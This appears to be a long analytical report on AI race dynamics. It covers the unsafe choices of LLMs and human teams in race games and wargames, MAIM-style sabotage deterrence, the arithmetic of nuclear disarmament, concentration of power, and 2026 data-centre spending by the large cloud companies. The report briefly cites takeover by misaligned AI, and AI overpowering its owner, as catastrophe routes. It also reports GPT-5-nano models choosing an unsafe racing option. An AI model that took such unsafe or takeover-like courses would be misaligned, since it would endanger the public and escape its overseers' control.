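Two OpenAI models also raced in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with group size, but the payoffs also changed with group size, so this is a poor test of the theory that more competitors make a race more dangerous. GPT-5-nano played unsafe more often when it was last than when it led (33% against 20%), but the reverse was true when the prompt described a bold executive. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurred because frequent unsafe play puts players in the lead, which also complicates the human data.

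### Wargames with governments and companies

In a wargame, players can negotiate, lie, spy and attack. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* that they ran between 2020 and 2024. Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn represents two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without seeing the other teams' choices, and it can keep its own choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice.

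No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. In a few games, the parties agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity did not. Pausing development before AI reached the most advanced level often prevented a catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such caution may be less realistic.

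This evidence is suggestive, but we can't use it to estimate how often real governments would cheat. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when waiting would have left them no later turn in which to win. The designers also wrote the rules so that companies race ahead unless governments intervene. Three of the designers refereed the games and later drew the lessons from memory, with written records of only 17 games. They rarely report how many times something happened. Most players already knew about AI risk, which makes their refusal to delay more striking, but none had a real company or country at stake.

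RAND has run a different kind of exercise, in which participants advise an American president during a crisis. Girven, writing for the RAND team, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of one scenario. Participants first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, then that an American company says it has AGI and wants government support. Those who feared falling behind China more than they feared the technology wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Participants more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

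In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the first-mover advantage and the shared harm decide the game. Participants who saw the same intelligence reports put different values on these two quantities and so recommended opposite policies. A government's choice could therefore depend on who takes part in the decision.

Unlike the experiment and the models of pacing, *Intelligence Rising* lets players attack the leader. In quite a few games, the side that was behind did so, with cyber weapons or military force, to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that a good outcome often required a treaty guaranteeing each side's autonomy, whoever won, because without one the losing side saw deployment as a threat to its existence.

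## Why rivals may not let anyone win outright

Most models of the race leave out attacks on the leader like those in *Intelligence Rising*, so somebody always wins in them. People who doubt that anybody will win may mean that rival states would sabotage or attack a project close to victory, that governments and the public should not let one company or country hold such power, or that a winner could not keep its lead. These claims need different evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

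### What a winner would have

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom *Against racing to AGI* quotes, defines a decisive strategic advantage as enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. Under their definition, a country that could dominate the world for only one year would not qualify.

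Dominating a rival could also bring heavy losses. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let its holder win with almost no losses. If some Chinese missiles survived, the United States might be able to defeat China but lose several cities. An American government in that position could well decide to leave China alone.

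*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would bring military dominance only if it met two conditions. The leap in capability must be sudden, because rivals could match a gradual one or interfere with it. It must also overcome nuclear deterrence, because a country cannot dominate a rival that can still destroy its cities.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could meet the second condition. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that an attacker could never test a disarming strike or a perfect missile shield under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, random movements and other ways to deliver its weapons.

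Having many warheads also helps the defender. If a country has 300 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, three survive on average, and the chance that none do is only about 5%. For a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.98% per warhead. These figures hold only if each warhead survives or fails independently, and a single flaw in the command system could disable many at once. Delaney thinks a country could prevent that by cutting the system off from outside networks.

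Rendall and colleagues are less confident that people can determine in advance whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They compare humans guessing about this to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it is not evidence that a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power.

Leaders might act on the fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, regardless of what it can do.

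### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that a threatened state would try to disable a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded, by means ranging from covert interference to physical attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

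Delaney points out that this is both a forecast that states will threaten each other's projects anyway and a recommendation that they make those threats more orderly. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) want governments to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, respond in graduated steps and let rivals verify what they are doing.

The nuclear comparison is loose, because mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM stops a project before it is finished. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first without facing retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons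 it could use to retaliate.

A rough calculation shows what the forecast depends on. A state that cares only about its own security should attack if

chance of domination × chance that the attack prevents it × loss from domination > cost of the attack.

Suppose the loss from domination is 100, an attack has an even chance of working, and the harm to the state from attacking, including the risk of a wider war, is 20. The state should then attack if it puts the chance of domination above 40%. According to the newsletter Import AI, the RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* considers similar factors: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what harm it would bring, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

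Patell and Guest estimate the chance of domination by multiplying the probabilities of three things a rival may be unsure about, which are whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. In this example, China should not attack if it puts each probability at 70%, which makes the chance of domination 34%, but it should if it puts each at 75%, which raises the chance to 42%. Modest reassurance can therefore matter a great deal, because a small change in belief can change the decision.

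Low-cost sabotage is attractive at much lower levels of fear. A covert operation with a cost of 1 and only a 10% chance of working would be worthwhile once the chance of domination passed 10%. So a state could have good reason to interfere with a rival's AI but no reason to start a war over it.

### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

**Unclear red lines.** A threat can deter only if the other side has some idea of what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people, as the trigger. But this is likely to arrive gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the work coding agents already do for AI engineers may be an early stage of it, and Delaney warns that a country could expand its computing power and training runs in steps so small that none would justify an attack.

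Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. Nobody knows how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. But the two cases differ, because a rival gains little by testing that limit in peacetime, while a government that expects AI to decide who rules the world has a strong reason to get as close to the limit as it can.

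Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence would need too many resources to stay secret. That is probably true of the buildings, but the same data centre can serve customers one day and automate AI research the next. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. A rival could see how much computing power a country had and still misjudge how the country was using it.

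According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a standoff in which rival governments deter each other by threatening sabotage needs security strong enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for the governments to see each other's progress and interfere. It would be hard to keep security within that range for long.

**Dispersed computing.** Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are hard to hide or bury, and that protecting them would take time and money away from research. If dispersal halved an attack's chance of success in the example above, from 50% to 25%, the attacker would have to put the chance of domination above 80%, instead of 40%, to justify attacking. But dispersal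 takes time, and a rival that saw it happening might decide to attack before it was finished.

An attack could escalate, because the attacker cannot know how the victim would respond. If the attacker's expected loss rose from 20 to 50, the example's threshold would reach 100%, so even the certainty of being dominated would not justify attacking. Mazarr, who worked on RAND's critique of MAIM, fears that both sides would watch each other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create this danger anyway, and that graduated responses would reduce it.

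MAIM might also fail to deter because a country that halts its programme loses much the same as one whose programme a rival destroys. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raised this objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. Suppose victory is worth 100, a project costs 10, and rivals would stop it 70% of the time. Racing is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20, compared with zero for halting. To make halting as attractive, rivals would have to impose a further loss of about 29 whenever they stopped the project. That means punishing the country as well as its AI programme, which brings back the danger of escalation.

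Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would be useful even if it failed to deter the target country, because the target would have to spend resources on protection and would reveal its intentions by persisting. This is a reasonable argument that sabotage would slow a race, but it no longer supports the claim that nobody would try to win.

### How likely an attack is

Delaney gives rough odds, with the United States as the leader and China as the threatened rival:

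| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down | 60% |

Delaney multiplies these to get a chance of about 25% that MAIM holds. Leaving out the third premise, which is about how America reacts, gives a 42% chance that attacks cause a delay of six months or more. The figures also imply a 17% chance that China attacks successfully and the United States carries on anyway, which is where the danger of a major war is greatest. These are one analyst's judgements, and the second and third estimates are related, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected America to hit back.

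In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged war unlikely in absolute terms. They also found that a country would be more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A plausible reason is that a country with a monopoly has better weapons, which make an attack more likely to work, and less to fear from retaliation.

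This finding complicates the usual assumption that a desperate laggard would attack the leader. If the winner is more likely to attack, the runner-up has a stronger reason to keep pace. The threat could also come from a country outside the race. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because Russia has little hope of competing.

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed country over what looks like harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where China and the United States could already end up fighting.

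These reassurances depend partly on leaders not taking AI too seriously. According to the RAND study of preventive attack, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage. As Import AI notes, governments need to be told how powerful AI might become if they are to make sensible policy, but telling them could make them more likely to attack.

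### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such a project would provoke the rivals it was meant to beat. Katzke and Futerman go further, arguing that the case for racing is self-defeating.

That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner decisive military power, and that governments are rational and know this. But a Chinese government that knew this would see an American project as a threat to China's existence. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this conclusion. China might not understand the stakes, which contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. America might keep the project secret, which they think impossible at the necessary scale. Or China might believe it could win the race itself, in which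 case the race must be close enough for America to lose.

A country that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how hard that would be, but they point out that AI strong enough to overpower a superpower's armed forces could also overpower its owner, and that control would be hardest during the sudden leap needed for dominance. Even if the AI stayed under control, the people who controlled it might no longer answer to courts, voters or Congress. A project with an 80% chance of clearing each of these three barriers would have only about a 50% chance of clearing them all.

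*Against racing to AGI* makes a broader version of this argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophes that racing makes more likely: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI that obeys its owner, preventive war, a cascade of smaller disruptions, and a gradual loss of human control as people hand more decisions to machines. They count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. The five rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. If each had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 23%. If racing doubled each chance to 10%, the chance of at least one would rise to 41%.

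The trap applies only to people who share its assumptions. Someone who thinks AI will merely make a country richer can favour fast development without expecting to dominate anyone, and Katzke and Futerman say that a general technological lead need not involve a race to superintelligence. The risk of war is also a weaker barrier than they suggest if the objections to sabotage are right, because even a rational, well-informed and badly frightened China might conclude that no attack would work.

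In that case, the logic again favours racing for a government that is confident of keeping control and does not mind concentrated power. But that government would have to explain why its rival would do nothing when faced with losing its independence. A government that expects China to give in peacefully assumes either that China doesn't believe a decisive advantage is possible or that China trusts the United States not to use one.

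### How a home government might limit a winner

Most of this reasoning treats the United States as a single player, although private companies are building its most capable AI. The American government has no guarantee that a company with a decisive advantage would obey it. Foreign governments may also see little difference between such a company and the government. Patell and Guest describe how Chinese military researchers regarded AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American power, even though DeepMind was a private company based in London.

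The objection to letting anyone win is partly moral, because even a well-meaning winner would be making decisions for people who had never agreed to its rule. A government that took this seriously could respond to a leading lab in several ways.

The state could nationalise an AI lab by buying it, seizing it or merging it with others. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put America's fissionable material under government ownership, is a precedent. Seizing a company could be harder, since in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the steel mills without authority from Congress. Nationalisation could end the race among American companies, but it would move the power from a company to the government. It would also make the project look more threatening to other countries.

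A government could require a licence to train or deploy models above some level of capability, which would let it stop the leading company at that level without owning the company. Licensing is closer to a halt than nationalisation is, because the regulator could refuse every application. But a regulator that trusted one company more than the others could also use licences to protect a monopoly. Contracts give the government weaker influence. Patell and Guest mention that in 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million.

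A government could force the leading AI lab to share its discoveries or access to its models with competitors. In a 1956 antitrust settlement, the telephone company AT&T agreed to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, mostly without charge. Sharing AI research would limit any one lab's lead and, in Gan's model, slow all the labs down, but it would also give more people access to dangerous capabilities.

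The White House could end up with more power than the company it set out to restrain. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly might empower a dictator within America, even if it was meant to protect democracy from China. An emergency would make this easier. Predd and colleagues report that some participants in RAND's crisis exercises wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

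Promises to use the power gently are hard to believe. Patell and Guest study how the United States might promise never to use AI to destroy another state's independence. Such a promise is credible only if an aggressive government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. If that government would gain 100 from domination and lose 30 from breaking the promise, it will make the same promise as a peaceful one, wait until it is strong enough and then break it. The government's aims may also change, either under a new president or under the same president once nobody could resist.

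Patell and Guest suggest measures that are harder to reverse, such as designing AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Delaney mentions a version in which the systems would also block attempts to build a successor without that safeguard. Similar rules could protect citizens from their own government. But somebody has to write the rules, and foreign governments would need a way to check that the system in use is the one they were shown.

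An international monopoly on advanced AI would put that power outside any one country's control, but its members would still have to agree on who would run it. Rendall and colleagues compare proposals for such a monopoly to the failed American plans of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and expect some of the same obstacles.

### Whether a lead would last

A lead matters less if others quickly catch up. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones. At today's pace of progress, that lead is too short to conquer anybody.

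Automated research could make the same six-month lead matter far more. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. A six-month lead would then equal five years of ordinary progress. Hendrycks and Khoja expect progress to accelerate even more sharply if AI systems take over research completely, and believe that the first country to reach that point could leave its rivals far behind.

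But the follower would get the same acceleration six months later. If progress then slowed because experiments, factories or chips could not keep up, the follower would reach the leader's level six months after the leader did. The lead would become permanent only if progress did not slow, the follower lacked something it needed, or the leader used the six months to hold the follower back.

Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven. Scientists would have to test an AI's discoveries, and manufacturers would have to build the products, so many advantages might take years to matter. A country could be ahead in cyberwarfare and level with its rivals in biology. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) suggests that a country that lost the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later by managing its risks better.

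Copying helps followers too. A company's research findings can leak, its staff can move to competitors, and a rival can train on its models' outputs. The most complete way to copy a model would be to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The thief would not need to repeat the training, but would still need chips to run the model. If the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, as Astral Codex Ten estimated in November 2025, China could run only about a tenth as many copies of the same model. And if stealing and setting up a model took two months while research was moving ten times as fast as it does today, the copy would be behind by the amount of progress that now takes 20 months.

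A lead is most likely to last if research speeds up suddenly, the leader has most of the chips, and its security is good. No evidence settles whether all three will be true, so it would be unwise to rely on either keeping a lead or being able to catch up.

### What a winner would do next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks supporters of a race what America would do if it got AGI a year or two before China. China would then know that AGI is possible, know more about how to build it, and have an urgent reason to do so. America could sabotage Chinese projects, bomb them, share the technology, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth before China caught up. If the government would refuse to carry out the plans open to the AGI, Branwen considers it no answer to say that the AGI will think of something.

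Leopold Aschenbrenner's answer is for the United States to use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first, that America could intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences, and that the American government would care enough about safety to use its lead for that purpose. Time is also a problem. If the lead is six months and safety work takes four, two months remain to impose a settlement on a nuclear power.

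America has held a monopoly on a weapon that looked decisive before. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Branwen argues that the American bomb ensured that other countries would want one. The project's original purpose, to build a bomb before Hitler did, had disappeared before the bomb was finished. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union early, which might have preserved the monopoly, but as Branwen says, such an attack was never going to happen.

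During its four-year nuclear monopoly, the United States neither prevented a Soviet bomb nor got the Soviet Union to accept international control, and it did not go to war to preserve the monopoly. This counts against the idea that a winner would automatically dominate. But an AI leader might have a larger advantage, because America had few bombs in the first years, and owning them did not help it invent better ones ten times as fast. An AI lead could also be easier to steal. Soviet spies brought home designs that still had to be turned into reactors and plutonium, while a thief who copied an AI model would have a finished product.

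### Restraint or keeping level

If countries expect their rivals to attack anyone close to winning, the race offers a smaller prize and becomes more dangerous. In the RAND race model, both changes make it easier for two countries to hold back together.

A credible threat of sabotage could help to enforce an agreement, because each side would know that the other could punish cheating without a court. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for American restraint. The threat could support a halt to training above an agreed level. It would do less to stop construction, because a new data centre might be serving ordinary customers and would be a poor reason to risk a war.

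The same fear can lead a country to build more. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, but he also wants America to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind, and to disperse its computing facilities and build duplicates. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly aim to make AI systems more resilient without restricting the pace of progress. Two countries that each insist on staying level can end up racing even if neither wants to win, because each has to prepare for the fastest progress the other might be making.

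Sarah Kreps thinks slowing down also has a strategic drawback, because the most dangerous time is the long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI. A faster and more open race might shorten that period. Miles Brundage answers in the same collection that speed makes companies and governments careless. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, and a government that believed it was close to a decisive advantage would have the strongest reason to hide its progress.

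If leads don't last, a unilateral pause is less frightening, because a country that stopped training stronger models could start again and catch up. Sabotage is also less likely, because, as Delaney notes, a China that expects to match American AI within months has little reason to risk a war to delay it. Anyone who argues against racing both because leads don't last and because rivals would sabotage the leader therefore needs to say whether they expect a lead to last long enough to be worth fighting over.

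The moral objection to concentrated power doesn't depend on that forecast. It applies to a monopoly that lasts only a few years, and to a friendly government as much as a hostile one. But a rule against letting anyone get too far ahead can be met either by holding back the leader or by helping everyone else catch up, and only holding back the leader slows AI down.

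## Why companies keep building data centres, and what stops them

A company that only wants to stay level with its rivals still has to build about as much as they do. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together had more than $210 billion in capital spending, which covers long-lasting assets such as chips and buildings. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies plan to spend $720 to $740 billion in all of 2026.

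### What the companies spend and earn

Free cash flow is the cash a company's ordinary business brings in, minus its capital spending. The table's figures are in billions of dollars and cover July to September 2026, except for those in the last column.

| | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Cloud revenue | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | −33.5 | 46.0 (up 39%) | 220 |
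| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 30.7 (up 103%) | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 18.6 | 33.2 (up 48%) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | – | 135–145 |

Most of these figures come from the companies' own results. The cash flow figures for Amazon and Microsoft come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. The revenue figures for Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, come from *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026).

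Only Microsoft covered its buildout from current income. Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion, $9.1 billion less than it spent, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026). Meta (2026) reported $32.8 billion of operating cash flow. Over twelve months, Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion, while it spent about $211 billion on property and equipment (Amazon, 2026).

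Profits look much healthier than cash flow. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the quarter, and Google's made $11.1 billion, more than three times as much as a year before. The gap between profit and cash flow is partly due to accounting. A company that buys a $60,000 server pays for it at once, but if the server lasts six years, the company deducts only $10,000 a year from its profit. Most of the cost of today's purchases therefore hasn't been deducted yet. Cloud revenue is also a loose measure of income from AI, because it includes ordinary storage and computing.

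Among the frontier labs, SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, spent $48.1 billion in nine months and expected to spend another $35 to $40 billion by the end of the year. Finance.ua puts SpaceX's planned spending for 2027 at $278 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so their demand shows up largely in cloud companies' revenue and capital spending. Amazon listed OpenAI among customers that had recently signed new cloud agreements.

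Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, Alphabet expects a significant increase, and no other leading company is forecasting a slowdown. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in.

### Why executives would rather build too much

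Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. He reasoned that a company can find other uses for spare data centres but may never win back a market it lacked the capacity to serve. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October 2026 that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in".

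Suppose a company loses 10 if it builds a data centre that stands idle, and 40 if it doesn't build one and customers turn up. If *q* is the chance that customers turn up, the expected cost is 10 × (1 − *q*) for building and 40 × *q* for not building. These are equal when *q* is 20%, so the company should build whenever *q* is higher than that. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many papers to buy before knowing how many people will want one.

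A company that follows this rule will usually have too much capacity. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, the company should build 80, because there is a 20% chance that somebody will need the eightieth. On average, 32 of the 80 units will stand idle, and unmet demand will be two units. Empty data centres in a bad year would therefore not prove that their owners had miscalculated.

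Rivals' orders change how likely demand must be to justify building. If nobody has spare capacity, a customer the company can't serve has to wait, and the company might lose only 10. It should then build only if the chance of demand is above 50%. If a rival has room, the customer leaves, the loss is 40, and the threshold falls to 20%. If the customer also takes years of future business, the loss might be 90 and the threshold 10%. Rivals' building also lowers the chance that the company will fill its own data centre, which should discourage it from building. But if that chance fell from 30% to 15% while the threshold fell from 20% to 10%, the company would still build.

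This reasoning can be sound for each company but wasteful for the industry as a whole. Suppose four companies bid for one customer, and each has a 25% chance of winning. Each builds a data centre, because 25% is above the 20% chance needed to justify building. One fills up and three stand empty, so the industry is certain to lose 30 on the empty ones.

The argument for building too much is weakest when every company accepts it, because idle capacity then costs more. A company that overbuilds alone in a growing market can wait for demand to catch up and order less the next year. Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment, about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure, generally last six years. It spent roughly $33 billion on this equipment in the third quarter, so leaving it idle for a year would waste between $5 billion and $6 billion. When every company overbuilds at once,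 prices fall too, and the spare capacity may find no buyer. If idle capacity then cost 40 instead of 10, companies would need a 50% chance of demand to justify building it.

So far there is more evidence of shortage than of glut. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports Jassy as saying that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up". That is more than two million chips a year. Meta has kept its AI agent, Muse, to the United States and Canada partly because it needs so much computing power, according to *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (The Business Times, 2026). In a summer survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies, none planned to cut their AI budget, according to *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS,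 2026). But such buyers can change their minds in a year, and a data centre takes much longer than that to pay for itself.

### Contracts that are hard to leave

By the end of September, Meta had promised about $825 billion in future payments, up from about $700 billion in July, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). Of this, $355.7 billion is for data centre and energy facility leases that have not yet begun, some of which start as late as 2036. Another $454.5 billion is for purchases that Meta generally cannot cancel on its own, including electricity and other companies' computing power, but also headsets and smart glasses. About $121 billion falls due in 2027, while Meta's operations currently bring in about $131 billion a year.

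Alphabet has committed to buy $924.4 billion of chips, servers, electricity and some video rights, according to its quarterly report (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). It also has $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have not started.

Commitments like these make it rational to carry on even when the outlook is poor. Suppose, in the example above, that contracts oblige the company to pay 7 of the 10 whether or not it finishes the data centre. Finishing now risks only another 3. If the customers come, finishing leaves the company 47 better off than stopping, because stopping would forgo the 40 and still cost 7. The company therefore needs only a 6% chance of demand to justify going ahead, down from 20%.

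Suppliers also have financial ties to their customers. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with backing from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud. If a chipmaker invests in a cloud company that spends the money on chips, the chipmaker's sales rise by the amount invested, although no outside customer has paid anything. This works like any other investment if the chips earn money. If they don't, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its future orders, so it has a reason to keep a struggling customer going.

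Circular deals account for only part of the boom. Rijo notes that Alphabet expects $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns, but that is only 3% of Alphabet's $567.7 billion order book. Alphabet's guarantees are a bigger worry. It has provided $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, and could have to pay if the tenants don't. Those bills would probably arrive when Alphabet's own customers were also cutting back.

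### What companies can cancel

Companies can change their spending forecasts, and abandoning a site costs them little before they install equipment. In April 2025, for example, Microsoft paused a $1 billion project in Licking County, Ohio, and kept the land. The pause did not signal a wider retreat, since Microsoft now spends about 45 times that much each quarter.

Leases differ in ways that can't be seen from their total value. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay rent on them from 2029 in Louisiana and 2028 in Texas. When it announced the Louisiana deal in 2025, Meta said the first lease would run for only four years. In return for this flexibility, it guaranteed part of the campus's value, so it could owe its partner a large payment if it leaves early.

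A company can also look for another buyer to take over its contract. Meta has promised to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud services over five years, an amount that may fall if the provider resells the capacity to others. If one company wants to leave a $10 billion contract during a shortage, another buyer might pay 90% of the price, so leaving would cost $1 billion. During a slump, the best offer might be 30%, and leaving would cost any company with such a contract $7 billion.

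A legal ban might release companies from contracts they could not drop by choice. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) advises developers to check whether their agreements let them withdraw if the law changes. Where such clauses exist, a government-imposed halt to construction could cost a company less than a voluntary halt of the same length.

### Investors and lenders

Alphabet's shares fell by 12.3% the day after it published its third-quarter results, which wiped out about $500 billion of market value. The company had already said that its spending would rise in 2027. According to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*, investors fear both that Alphabet will spend too much and that it will fall behind by spending too little. A chief executive who cut spending to ease the first fear would therefore make the second worse.

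Investors have become more sceptical. In a Bank of America survey that PYMNTS cites, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending. But a falling share price does not reduce the cash a company has, and Meta's outside shareholders could not easily force a change, because Mark Zuckerberg controls the company and its new class of shares carries no votes.

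Lenders have more direct power, but it is limited. The four companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarters, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. If none of them could borrow or use savings, those that spent more than they generated would have to cut roughly $50 billion in total. The five would still spend about $180 billion, some 70% more than a year earlier. Amazon would have to cut its spending by more than 40%.

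The companies also have savings. Alphabet holds $265.1 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover a shortfall of $9.1 billion a quarter for seven years. If it spent an extra $100 billion a year without earning more, the money would last about two years.

Smaller builders are much more exposed to a loss of credit. CoreWeave and Nebius rent out AI chips and plan to invest $38 billion and $27 billion respectively. Both depend on borrowed money, some of it secured on the chips. *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (聯合新聞網, 2026) reports that rising interest rates have made investors worry that lenders will withdraw. A credit squeeze could stop some of these companies from building, but it would only slow the largest companies unless customers also stopped paying for AI.

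### Electricity, chips and memory

Microsoft planned $50 billion of capital spending for the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion, because some of its suppliers of computing capacity delivered late. Its demand for capacity had not fallen, and Amy Hood, its finance chief, expects part of the delayed capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027.

Spending can also rise without more construction. Hood said that higher memory and storage prices would account for part of the growth in Microsoft's spending in early 2027. If equipment prices rose by 20%, $170 billion would buy only what $142 billion buys now. Growth in capital spending therefore overstates growth in computing power when shortages push up the price of parts.

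Scarcity also limits what one company's restraint can achieve. Suppose chip factories can make 100 units and companies want 130. If one company cancels an order for 20, the others still want 110, so the factories still sell all 100 and the cancelled chips go to a competitor. Total sales don't fall until cancellations exceed 30. This supports the claim that others will take the place of a company that stops, but only while the shortage lasts.

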